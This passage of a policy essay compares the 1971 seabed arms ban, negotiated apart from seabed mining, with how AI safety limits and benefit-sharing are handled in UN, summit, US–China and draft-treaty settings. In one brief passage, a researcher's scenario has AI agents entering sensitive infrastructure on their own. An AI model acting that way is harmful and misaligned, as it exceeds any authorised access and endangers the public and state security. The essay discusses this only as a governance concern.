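Poast also studied whether linkage makes countries keep their promises. *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (2013) examines buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are fighting or have recently fought. These states are a hard test because their allies have strong reasons to abandon them. According to the dissertation, buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and occupations than other buffer states, and their allies broke the alliance terms less often.

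These results do not imply that a resource regime would have helped the seabed ban. The trade offers in Poast's data were meant to make an alliance more attractive, whereas a strong mining agency would have made the arms treaty less attractive to the United States.

Linkage can also change domestic politics. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied American trade negotiations with Japan and the European Union from 1970 to 1999 and found that both were more willing to open their farm markets when the negotiating institutions tied agriculture to industrial goods. She argued that higher stakes help governments overcome opposition at home, presumably because manufacturers then have a reason to argue against the farmers. The American navy was in a similar position to the manufacturers in the law-of-the-sea talks because it wanted passage through straits, but it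 had no such interest in a seabed ban.

Governments may also combine issues to stop one agreement from damaging another. Johnson and Urpelainen (2012), in *A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation*, argued that this is the main reason for combining them. When cooperation on one issue helps with the other, governments benefit even if they keep the two separate, but when it gets in the way, they have to coordinate. Johnson and Urpelainen tested the argument on environmental agreements.

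The seabed talks had this problem because a 12-mile arms zone threatened the American position on territorial seas. Article IV reduced the threat with a disclaimer, so the two governments did not have to negotiate both subjects together. But a disclaimer can deal only with legal side effects. It could not have stopped a mining agency from interfering with a seabed listening device, which was one of Nitze's worries.

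Much of the theory assumes that somebody has already decided to link the issues. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations*, made that decision part of their model. Countries first vote on whether to link two agreements, and linkage needs a unanimous vote. They then decide what to sign, and finally set their policies. One agreement, such as a cut in pollution, benefits both members and outsiders, while the other, such as joint research, benefits mainly its members.

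Linking the pollution agreement to the research can attract countries to it, because they must join it to share in the research. But linkage can drive away countries that wanted only the research. In the model, a country votes for linkage only if its worst result with linkage beats its best result without it. Under this demanding rule, the great powers in the numerical example would vote against linkage, since they do better with a separate ban.

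Carraro and Marchiori also describe earlier work by Alesina and colleagues, who found that agreements covering many issues may attract fewer countries than narrow ones. The seabed treaties do not fit this finding well, since the Law of the Sea Convention covers far more than the arms treaty and has many more parties. Countries without navies or nuclear weapons may have seen little reason to join a treaty about nuclear mines.

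Separating the issues also removes a way to enforce agreements. Under a combined seabed treaty, a country that planted a nuclear mine might also have lost its mining rights, though in practice the seabed arms ban has hardly needed enforcing. The theoretical paper *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* concludes that linkage strengthens enforcement when the issues are independent of each other. It strengthens enforcement more when they are substitutes, because losing both agreements at once then hurts a country more than the two separate losses added together. When the issues are complements, so that each agreement is worth more alongside the other, linkage makes cooperation harder.

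### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968, while governments were still deciding where to discuss seabed weapons. It allows the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China to keep their nuclear weapons if they join. All other parties promise never to acquire any and accept international inspection of their nuclear activities. On the scale used above, this limit alone might have been worth +3 to the nuclear powers and −1 to a country thinking of building a bomb, so such a country needed something in return.

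Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty affirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and requires those that can to cooperate in developing it. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. The American and Soviet drafts of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico and other countries without nuclear weapons pressed for a binding article, and the co-chairmen included one in their next draft.

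Nuclear cooperation is well suited to linkage because suppliers can refuse it to outsiders, like the joint research in Carraro and Marchiori's model, although in 2008 the main supplier countries agreed to permit nuclear trade with India, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The disarmament commitment in Article VI is a weaker return because it sets no deadline, and countries without nuclear weapons have complained for decades about the lack of progress. Nearly every country has still joined the treaty. The bargain probably helped, but many governments also had a clear interest in keeping their neighbours from getting the bomb.

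The seabed ban required much less from countries without nuclear weapons. They had none to put on the seabed, and many were already promising not to acquire any, so the sponsors did not need to offer them a mining regime in exchange for their consent. Coastal states did object, mostly over inspectors and continental shelves, but the negotiators could address some of these objections within the treaty.

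Linking issues can also let a dispute over one block agreement on the rest. In 2015 the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document because the parties could not settle how to pursue a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. A review conference on seabed arms control could not have failed over nickel prices, because a different forum dealt with nickel.

### Did anyone want the weapons?

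Separation may deserve little credit for the 1971 treaty if the treaty banned only weapons that nobody wanted. The State Department's record of the May 1968 meeting on seabed arms control gives this explanation considerable support. None of the seabed missile schemes that General Wheeler described was in the five-year programme. Hornig, the president's science adviser, said the deep ocean was not then an attractive place for strategic weapons. He doubted that the United States would want to leave many nuclear weapons far from its shores, where it would have to protect them from theft and accidental triggering. Another official, Wenk, said that one small research submarine had cost $60 million and that a working weapons system would cost enormously more.

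Wenk thought crude nuclear mines might appeal to a country with few nuclear weapons, such as China. Nitze replied that countries did not usually lay mines in peacetime, and that in wartime the treaty would be ineffective. China did not join the treaty until 1991, so it was not bound by it for two decades.

Wheeler asked the other officials to think twenty years ahead, because improvements in Soviet weapons might make the ocean floor a desirable place for American missiles. Foster answered that it was usually easier to agree not to build weapons than to get rid of existing ones. A year later, the State Department told its diplomats that agreement might become impossible once deployments started. Low demand in 1969 was therefore a reason to negotiate quickly, and the treaty could still be useful if demand rose later.

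The treaty prohibited nothing its sponsors wanted, partly because American officials designed the ban that way. Their draft covered only fixed weapons and left the United States free to deploy mobile ones. It would have ruled out one of Wheeler's ideas, missiles in tunnels under the seabed, but allowed another, a missile-carrying submarine platform called the "ULM".

The broader Soviet ban, which would have covered American listening devices, failed even though negotiators discussed it in the same small committee as the narrower ban and equally apart from mining. Its failure also suggests that demand for the equipment mattered, since separating an arms limit from economic questions was not enough when a great power wanted to keep the equipment.

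Separation was also not always necessary when demand was low. Governments accepted limits on weapons and a ban on territorial claims together in the Outer Space Treaty, probably because neither required the great powers to give up much at the time. On the seabed, territorial claims involved oil, fish and the movement of submarines, so combining them with the weapons ban would have required governments to give up much more.

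But low demand for seabed weapons does not fully explain the treaty. In 1968 the U.S. government had no firm plans for seabed missiles, yet it could not agree on a proposal, partly because the Defense Department worried about the effects on the law of the sea. If the Joint Chiefs had delayed the 12-mile arms zone until governments agreed on free passage through straits, which took until 1982, the ban might have been delayed by thirteen years. The State Department argued successfully for separating the two questions, and the joint draft followed within weeks.

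This is good evidence that separation helped with territorial seas and straits, but the evidence about minerals is thinner. The American papers show officials worrying that the Seabed Committee might take over the weapons question, but they do not record any country about to block the ban unless it got a mining regime. Most developing countries voted for the ban when they could have held it up, which suggests they would not have pushed such a threat very far.

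### What can one case establish?

The seabed treaty shows that governments can limit weapons in a place before settling who owns it. In 1967, France's delegate had come close to saying that ownership must be settled first, although the Antarctic Treaty was already a counterexample.

The seabed case cannot show how often separation works, or how much it contributed to the ban. States gave up little by accepting the ban, and they negotiated it separately. Either fact could have made agreement easier. The move to Geneva removed parties as well as issues, which Sebenius would count as two different changes. A smaller committee might have produced the ban even if it had also discussed mining.

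A better test would be a negotiation in which nobody wanted the weapons but governments still tied the ban to an expensive economic demand. If that ban failed, the case for separating issues would be much stronger. The seabed talks can't serve as this test because governments separated the two subjects before anyone had estimated the cost of the mining regime.

Statistical studies can compare many negotiations, but researchers may not see when governments link issues. McKibben's *To Link or Not to Link?* identified attempts to add or remove issues in the UN climate talks using archived webcasts, and checked them where possible against daily reports that left out some statements. That method would have missed the most important attempt to link issues in the seabed talks, because the Joint Chiefs made it in a secret memorandum. Historians can study it now because the American government has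 published its files.

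## Are AI safety limits and AI benefit-sharing being negotiated together or apart?

Governments mostly discuss AI safety limits and benefit-sharing together, in forums that produce non-binding texts, and discuss military AI separately. Safety limits are agreed restrictions on developing or deploying dangerous AI systems, and benefit-sharing means giving other countries access to AI systems, computing power, skills or income. The dialogue that the United States and China began in September 2026 also covers both "risks and benefits", but its published agenda does not mention access to the best American chips, the benefit China most obviously lacks. The United States controls that access through export rules, which it can change without negotiating.

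### Two resolutions in 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, 78/265, on 21 March 2024. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. In the resolution, which is on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development, the Assembly asks governments both to encourage safeguards and risk assessment and to help developing countries get access to the technology.

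China led the second, resolution 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024. It is about capacity-building, or helping poorer countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use AI. It also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". China could quote that phrase against American export controls, although the resolution does not mention them.

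The Assembly adopted both the American and Chinese resolutions without a vote, and the United States co-sponsored the Chinese one. The two governments could support each other's resolutions because neither resolution obliged them to do anything. The texts also overlap, since the American one includes a good deal about development and the Chinese one repeats the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". Both cover only non-military AI.

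### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024 governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a UN declaration on digital cooperation, to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting on how to govern it. Resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025 set the terms for both and again limited them to non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Their reports must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The United States opposed even this limited role, and it and Paraguay cast the only votes against when the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2.

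The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and other groups. The resolution scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Their long list of subjects includes safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in capacity between countries, human rights, human oversight, open-source models, and ways to make national rules work together. Safety and access are therefore on the same agenda. But the outcome is a summary written by the co-chairs, so governments do not have to negotiate a text, and no country has to make concessions on safety to gain something on access.

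The exclusion of military AI leaves an unclear boundary between military and civilian systems. The panel may study a commercial model that can help someone break into a power grid or design a pathogen because it is a civilian product, even though an army might want the same model. Pardo faced a similar difficulty in 1967 with tracking devices that could follow either fish or submarines.

China wants the United Nations to lead in governing AI. On 28 September 2026 a reporter asked its Foreign Ministry whether US-China talks would be enough to govern AI worldwide. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that China supported the UN as "the main channel" and wanted a fair and equitable system, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). President Trump, by contrast, has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist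 regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

One binding agreement outside the UN is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 and which non-European countries can also join. Parties must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention exempts national defence and sets no limit on how capable a system may be, so it is a safety agreement only in a broad sense.

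### From Bletchley to Delhi

The AI summits began with safety and took up benefits later. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In Seoul in May 2024, the hosts added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. At the same summit, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable.

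By the Paris meeting of February 2025, the summit's title no longer included the word "safety", and the meeting was called the AI Action Summit. Vice President Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026 moved further towards development. Much of its declaration, which both the United States and China endorsed, is about wider access to computing power, data and skills. The declaration also notes a voluntary charter on spreading AI more widely.

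Safety stayed on the agenda as the summits took up benefits. It was one of Delhi's working themes, and the second edition of the international scientific report on AI safety, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, appeared shortly before the Delhi summit. But the pressure on governments to agree on limits eased as the agenda widened, and none of the four summits produced a commitment that a country could be held to. The wider agenda may not be the cause, since the American administration that took office in January 2025 would probably have resisted limits even at a summit devoted only to them.

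The 21-economy Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) has discussed the subject in much the same way. Chen Xu, who chaired its senior officials' meeting this year, said members had discussed "the safe deployment and responsible application of AI" and, for the first time, the role of data in AI's growth. CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* reports that he spoke of an important consensus but does not describe its terms.

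### Military AI has its own talks

The oldest official talks on AI limits concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. A Group of Governmental Experts has discussed them in Geneva since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. The group works by consensus, so any party can block a text.

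In 2023 the parties told the group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same draft, much as resolution 2467 A let governments discuss seabed weapons without settling where the seabed began. The United States and Russia have resisted a new binding treaty. The group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

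Countries impatient with the consensus rule have also taken the subject to the General Assembly, which held consultations in New York in May 2025. A majority there can act without the agreement of the military powers, but it can only make recommendations. The talks on seabed weapons moved the other way, from New York to Geneva.

The Assembly has a separate item on military AI in general, which covers uses such as intelligence and planning as well as weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had started the REAIM conferences on responsible military AI, sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on the subject in December 2024. At the third REAIM conference, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing document, and the United States and China were not among them.

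None of these talks deals with access to civilian AI, so they come closest to the 1969 separation of seabed arms control from the law of the sea. But they concern how armies use AI, while much of the worry about AI safety is about what companies build.

### What the US–China dialogue covers

On 24 September 2026, China's Commerce Ministry announced that China and the United States had held a "first dialogue" on AI during their eighth round of economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). According to a fuller version of the statement in 华尔街见闻's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the session in New York. The talks also covered reciprocal tariff cuts and a board to manage trade. This was the first AI session under the trade mechanism, but American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva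 in May 2024 to discuss AI, without reaching an agreement.

Trump and Xi Jinping then gave the dialogue a formal existence at their Washington summit. The two accounts of what they agreed nearly match:

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | In November |
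| Other result | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |

The American wording comes from the fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, so the term does not limit the dialogue to machines smarter than people.

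Both purposes have been put in writing, but officials have since spoken almost entirely about safety. Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also mentioned keeping human judgment in command of the technology and having the two countries promptly warn each other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Exchanging practices would limit neither country, because a laboratory could learn how its rivals test their models and go on releasing its own as before.

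The incident channel is the most concrete item. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* describes a scenario from the researcher Christopher LaRoche in which AI agents get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure by themselves. Neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A hotline could help, but only if the two sides agree on what counts as an incident. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify, and who would staff each end of the line.

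The AI safety channel is separate from the military ones. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. If an AI system caused an incident at sea or in a military network, someone would have to decide which channel to use.

### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that, by China's account, they promised greater cooperation on AI. The Korea Times had expected this meeting to be the promised exchange, and if it was, the governments held it when they had planned to.

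But officials also seem to have planned their own session. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, said both sides had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it under the trade mechanism. It also put the September deadline in the fourth quarter of the year, which would allow a meeting as late as December. No other public account confirms the date, and it is unclear whether the session took place.

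The leaders' meeting produced one possible limit. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying both that humans should be involved in "any" military decisions and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not.

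No text settles which he meant. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned the understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader, but so far it rests on Bessent's description.

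Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail about what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. The announcement is still a change for Trump, who had argued that regulating AI would help China win. Before the meeting, The Straits Times reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

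### Are chips on the table?

Neither government has listed chip exports among the dialogue's subjects, though the word "benefits" is broad enough to include them and nothing in the published terms rules them out. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that AI chips were not mentioned in Trump's opening remarks in Shenzhen or in China's account of the meeting.

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department separately tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule affects how much computing power those five countries can get, but they are not part of the US–China dialogue.

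Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that China may buy under licence, but sales have stalled. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because China was building its own chips. According to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping its licensed chips of that generation to China. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would not mind selling none. China's Foreign Ministry calls the US export controls "economic coercion".

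Bessent says the controls and the military understanding do not affect each other. He told CNBC that keeping humans involved had "nothing to do with competition", and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. In that view, denying China chips is itself a safety measure, so Washington would be unlikely to offer them in return for Chinese restraint.

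The trade talks and the AI dialogue are linked to some extent in practice, and Bessent leads both. According to American press reports cited by HeadTopics, Trump had put off tougher chip limits, and when a reporter asked about his advisers' disagreements over China, he said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". China has leverage too. It has threatened countermeasures, and a truce that keeps its rare earths and other critical minerals flowing to American industry expires in January. But in these exchanges the two governments are trading chips against minerals and tariffs, and neither has publicly proposed exchanging chips for limits on AI development.

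Countries now also negotiate the benefits of AI through alliances. In mid-November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting the AI supply chain. The signatories aim to keep sensitive technology from hostile buyers and plan working groups on uses of AI, supply chains and security. Singapore signed, although it is one of the countries that need licences under the new chip rule.

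China's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that AI was the common wealth of all humanity and that nobody should form closed "small circles" around it, according to etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026). Her phrase is close to Malta's "common heritage of mankind", but Malta was describing the deep seabed, which no state yet owned. The leading AI models and chips already have owners, several of them Chinese, and Mao did not offer to share the models or chips.

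The table gives the position at the end of November 2026.

| Forum | Who takes part | Safety limits, benefits or both? | Anything binding in prospect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolutions on civilian AI | All UN members | Both | No, they are recommendations |
| UN scientific panel | 40 independent experts | Both, as subjects of research | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | UN members, companies, researchers and others | Both | No, only a co-chairs' summary |
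| AI summits | Governments and companies the host invites | Both, with more on benefits since 2025 | No, voluntary pledges |
| APEC | 21 Asia-Pacific economies | Both | No |
| Council of Europe convention | European and other states that join | Limits, mainly to protect human rights | Yes, for states that ratify |
| Geneva experts on autonomous weapons | Parties to the 1980 weapons convention | Limits on weapons only | Possible, but any party can block it |
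| REAIM conferences | Governments that choose to attend | Limits on military use only | No |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Both in its terms, mostly safety in what officials describe | No treaty; an incident channel and undefined "guardrails" |
| Supply-chain declaration | United States and nine partners | Benefits for partners, with security controls | A signed pledge, with working groups to follow |

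## Would separation with disclaimer clauses work for an AI safety agreement?

A disclaimer clause could let governments agree to limit AI development while they kept arguing about export controls, patents and shares of the profits. But the clause could protect only their legal positions. A limit on training AI systems restricts the same chips and models that produce the economic benefits, so it would help some countries' industries and hold back others even with the clause. Separation therefore looks more workable for limits that cost industry little, such as safety audits, than for a ban on large training runs.

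### What four draft treaties say about benefits

Most proposals for AI safety treaties set a limit on computing power. Developers train a model by running a huge number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), on specialised chips. Models trained with more FLOP tend to be more capable. The chips are expensive and come from few suppliers, so governments could count them and check how owners use them.

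The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

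This agreement would let people keep using existing AI systems. Its technical body could also exempt safe activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even when they exceed the limit. But only members could own or run the chips that need supervision, so countries would have to join to get most of the benefits.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, has the same training limit but different institutions. Every member would have a vote in a conference, and a 15-member council would make most decisions. A new agency would track all sales of AI chips. It would normally approve sales between members and refuse sales to anyone else. Members could also voluntarily contribute to helping one another use safe AI.

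Both drafts include a note that separate treaties would probably cover their different parts, as happened with nuclear weapons. The note lists the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the later American and Soviet arms reductions. These examples support dividing a large subject among several treaties, but they do not show governments keeping benefits out of the treaty that sets the limits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains both limits and benefits, and Scher and colleagues say they modelled their preamble on its promise to share peaceful nuclear technology.

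*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) covers benefits in a separate, one-sentence article. Article VII would oblige members to "collaborate in good-faith" on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally, but it sets no amount, deadline or method. Article V of the Seabed Arms Control Treaty contained a similar promise about further disarmament, and no second treaty followed.

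The draft closest to separation is the "conditional" treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). Developers of large models would have to pass audits, and governments would pause a model only if public safety institutes found its risks unacceptable. The paper leaves global inequality outside its scope and recommends no provisions for sharing benefits. Yet it concludes that an agreement may need incentives to work, and that benefit-sharing and trade are the most promising ones.

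| Draft | Limit on AI | What it says about benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | No training above 10^24 FLOP | Existing systems stay in use, with exemptions for safe activities; supervised chips for members only |
| If Anyone Builds It | The same | Exemptions for safe activities; easier chip sales between members; voluntary funding |
| Miotti | The same | A duty to collaborate in good faith |
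| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits of large models, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Nothing in the recommended provisions |

### Benefits as a reason to join

Researchers first approached AI benefit-sharing mainly as a development issue. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2025) lists inclusive growth and technological self-determination for poorer countries among the motives for sharing. An earlier paper, *Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing*, also discusses whether sharing could strengthen cooperation on AI governance.

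In their summary of the GovAI report, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between sharing resources, access and profits. Under a safety treaty, sharing resources could mean giving a country its own chips, which would add to the hardware that inspectors have to find and watch. If the country instead rents time on a supervised cluster abroad, it can use AI without being able to train a dangerous model in secret. Sharing profits is the safest option, but a treaty that stops companies from building better models may also leave them with less profit to share.

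The MIRI Technical Governance Team chose the middle option in a post about countries that stay outside its proposed agreement. It suggests letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes. Richer members would also give poorer ones technical help and pay part of their costs. Countries that refused to join would lose access to chips and could face bans on selling their AI services to members.

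Trade could provide a similar incentive. Scholefield and colleagues discuss a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify whether countries met AI safety standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the United States and China took part, other governments would have a strong commercial reason to join. A leading AI power could also benefit from sharing, since it may want more foreign customers for its models.

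These offers are all aimed at countries behind the frontier, but the leading country may need persuading too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on enforcing agreements through controls built into chips, models a simple game in which two rivals can race or cooperate. In this game, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race may still prefer an agreement, depending on how much it values winning and how likely it thinks catastrophe is. If the leader would rather race, the other country could offer it concessions.

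A simplified version with invented numbers shows when a concession would be necessary. Suppose an agreement is worth 1 to each country, winning the race is worth 2, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose also that the leader wins 80 per cent of races that do not end in catastrophe.

| Chance that racing ends in catastrophe | Leader expects from racing | Follower expects from racing | Result |
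|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.32 | Leader refuses an agreement worth 1 |
| 20 per cent, with a concession worth 0.3 | 1.28 | 0.32 | Both sign, with 1.3 for the leader and 0.7 for the follower |
| 40 per cent | 0.6 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.96 | 0.6 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.24 | Both sign without a concession |

At the lower risk, a safety agreement succeeds only as part of a trade, but at the higher risk it succeeds by itself. Whether governments have to link limits on AI to economic questions therefore depends partly on how great they think the risk is, and people who disagree about linkage may be disagreeing about the risk.

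In this example, the country that is behind pays the country that is ahead to stop, whereas Malta proposed payment in the opposite direction.

### The case for separation

None of these writers argues at length for negotiating AI limits apart from benefits, but MIRI's work contains most of the case for doing so, starting with urgency. According to Scher and colleagues, better methods have been cutting the computation needed to reach a given capability to about a third of the previous year's amount. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would therefore have to fall to about a ninth of that after two years to stay equally strict.

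The Seabed Arms Control Treaty took roughly two years from the first Soviet draft to signature, while the law-of-the-sea conference took nine. If the trend in AI lasted nine years, the equivalent limit would fall by a factor of nearly 20,000, to about 5 × 10^19 FLOP. Nobody can rely on the trend lasting that long, but even a much slower one would leave inspectors with far smaller clusters to find. MIRI's team worries that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough.

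Governments are not ready to sign the limit either, which weakens this argument. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not yet exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Negotiators could work on benefits in the meantime. Urgency becomes a good reason for separation once the main governments want a limit and only the economic terms are delaying it.

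Another argument is that a limit could begin with a small group of countries, which could agree on it without first satisfying the rest of the world. Nvidia and other American companies design most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and Korean and American companies supply the specialised memory. The MIRI Technical Governance Team concludes that if China, the United States and their close allies joined, an outside country would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

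This would not keep the agreement effective for long without other members. The same post explains that outside countries could host secret projects for members or attract their researchers, and that monitoring those countries would be expensive. They might also eventually find methods that need fewer chips. Their cooperation therefore becomes more valuable as the technology spreads, so a coalition that expects to need it might do better to make an offer early.

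Economic disputes can also last for decades, as the one over the proceeds of seabed mining has. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) write in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that rivalry between the United States and China significantly influences how the benefits of AI spread around the world. A safety treaty that required a fair distribution of AI first would have to wait for some settlement of that rivalry.

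Space law gives this argument some support. *A pragmatic approach to sovereignty on Mars* (2015) notes that the spacefaring countries signed the Outer Space Treaty, which calls the exploration of space the province of all mankind, but rejected the Moon Treaty, which made the Moon's resources a common heritage. They could accept a general statement about mankind, but not one that might give other countries a claim on their investments. They would probably accept Miotti's single sentence on benefits for the same reason, and it would give poor countries about as little as the Outer Space Treaty does.

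But a package could offer each member a fixed amount of supervised computing time and leave everything else for later, including how the whole world shares AI. The law-of-the-sea conference tried to settle far more than that, so the nine years it took are weaker evidence of how long a bargain with two or three parts would take.

### The case for linkage

The strongest reason to include benefits is to win the consent of countries without frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) examines how governments could encourage participation in new AI regimes and also promote the contribution of frontier models to health and prosperity. A training limit would give a country with no advanced chips some protection even if it stayed out, as long as others obeyed, so a benefit that only members receive would give it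 a reason to join.

The coalition could use threats instead. MIRI's team proposes sanctions and, as a last resort, allowing members to sabotage or seize hardware. Threats may be enough to stop a country from buying chips, but they are a poor way to get its help with inspections or to persuade its officials to report a secret laboratory.

Compensation is a harder question, because limiting AI always means giving up some benefits. The drawbacks that Scher and colleagues list for their agreement include the loss of useful AI capabilities, harm to industry and financial markets, and the end of the American lead. A country that hoped to develop its own models would lose that chance, possibly for decades, and could reasonably ask those who had already built powerful models to compensate it for some of the loss.

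MIRI could reply that avoiding extinction is worth more to a country than anything a fund could pay it. That is a good answer if the risk is as high as MIRI believes. But the governments that need persuading put the risk much lower, so they will see a definite economic loss in return for an uncertain gain in safety.

The two MIRI-linked drafts also differ over fairness. Scher and colleagues' draft would give the United States and China a veto over nearly every important decision. Its inspectors could stop a monitored training run in India or Brazil, though neither country would at first have a vote on the executive council. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects where power lies and keeps decisions quick. Nepal objected to a similar arrangement in Geneva in 1969.

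If Anyone Builds It would spread power more widely through its elected council seats. This might partly meet the demand for fairness without transferring wealth. Governments could negotiate voting rights in the safety treaty and leave money to another forum. Countries that mainly want a say might accept that, but a council vote would not provide electricity and computers to those that need them.

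Separation may also only postpone the economic argument. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that most proposed limits are meant to end because they forgo potential benefits. None of the nuclear, biological, naval and environmental agreements he examines lists specific conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. He recommends that an AI agreement last for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely continue.

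Any decision to relax the limit would reopen the economic questions. Finke warns that companies would work to meet the conditions for relaxing it, regardless of their purpose, and that others might try to keep the limits after the danger had passed. MIRI's team suggests that leaders may want progress on unemployment and the concentration of power before lifting the halt it proposes. If they did, these issues would return to the safety treaty even if its drafters had kept them out.

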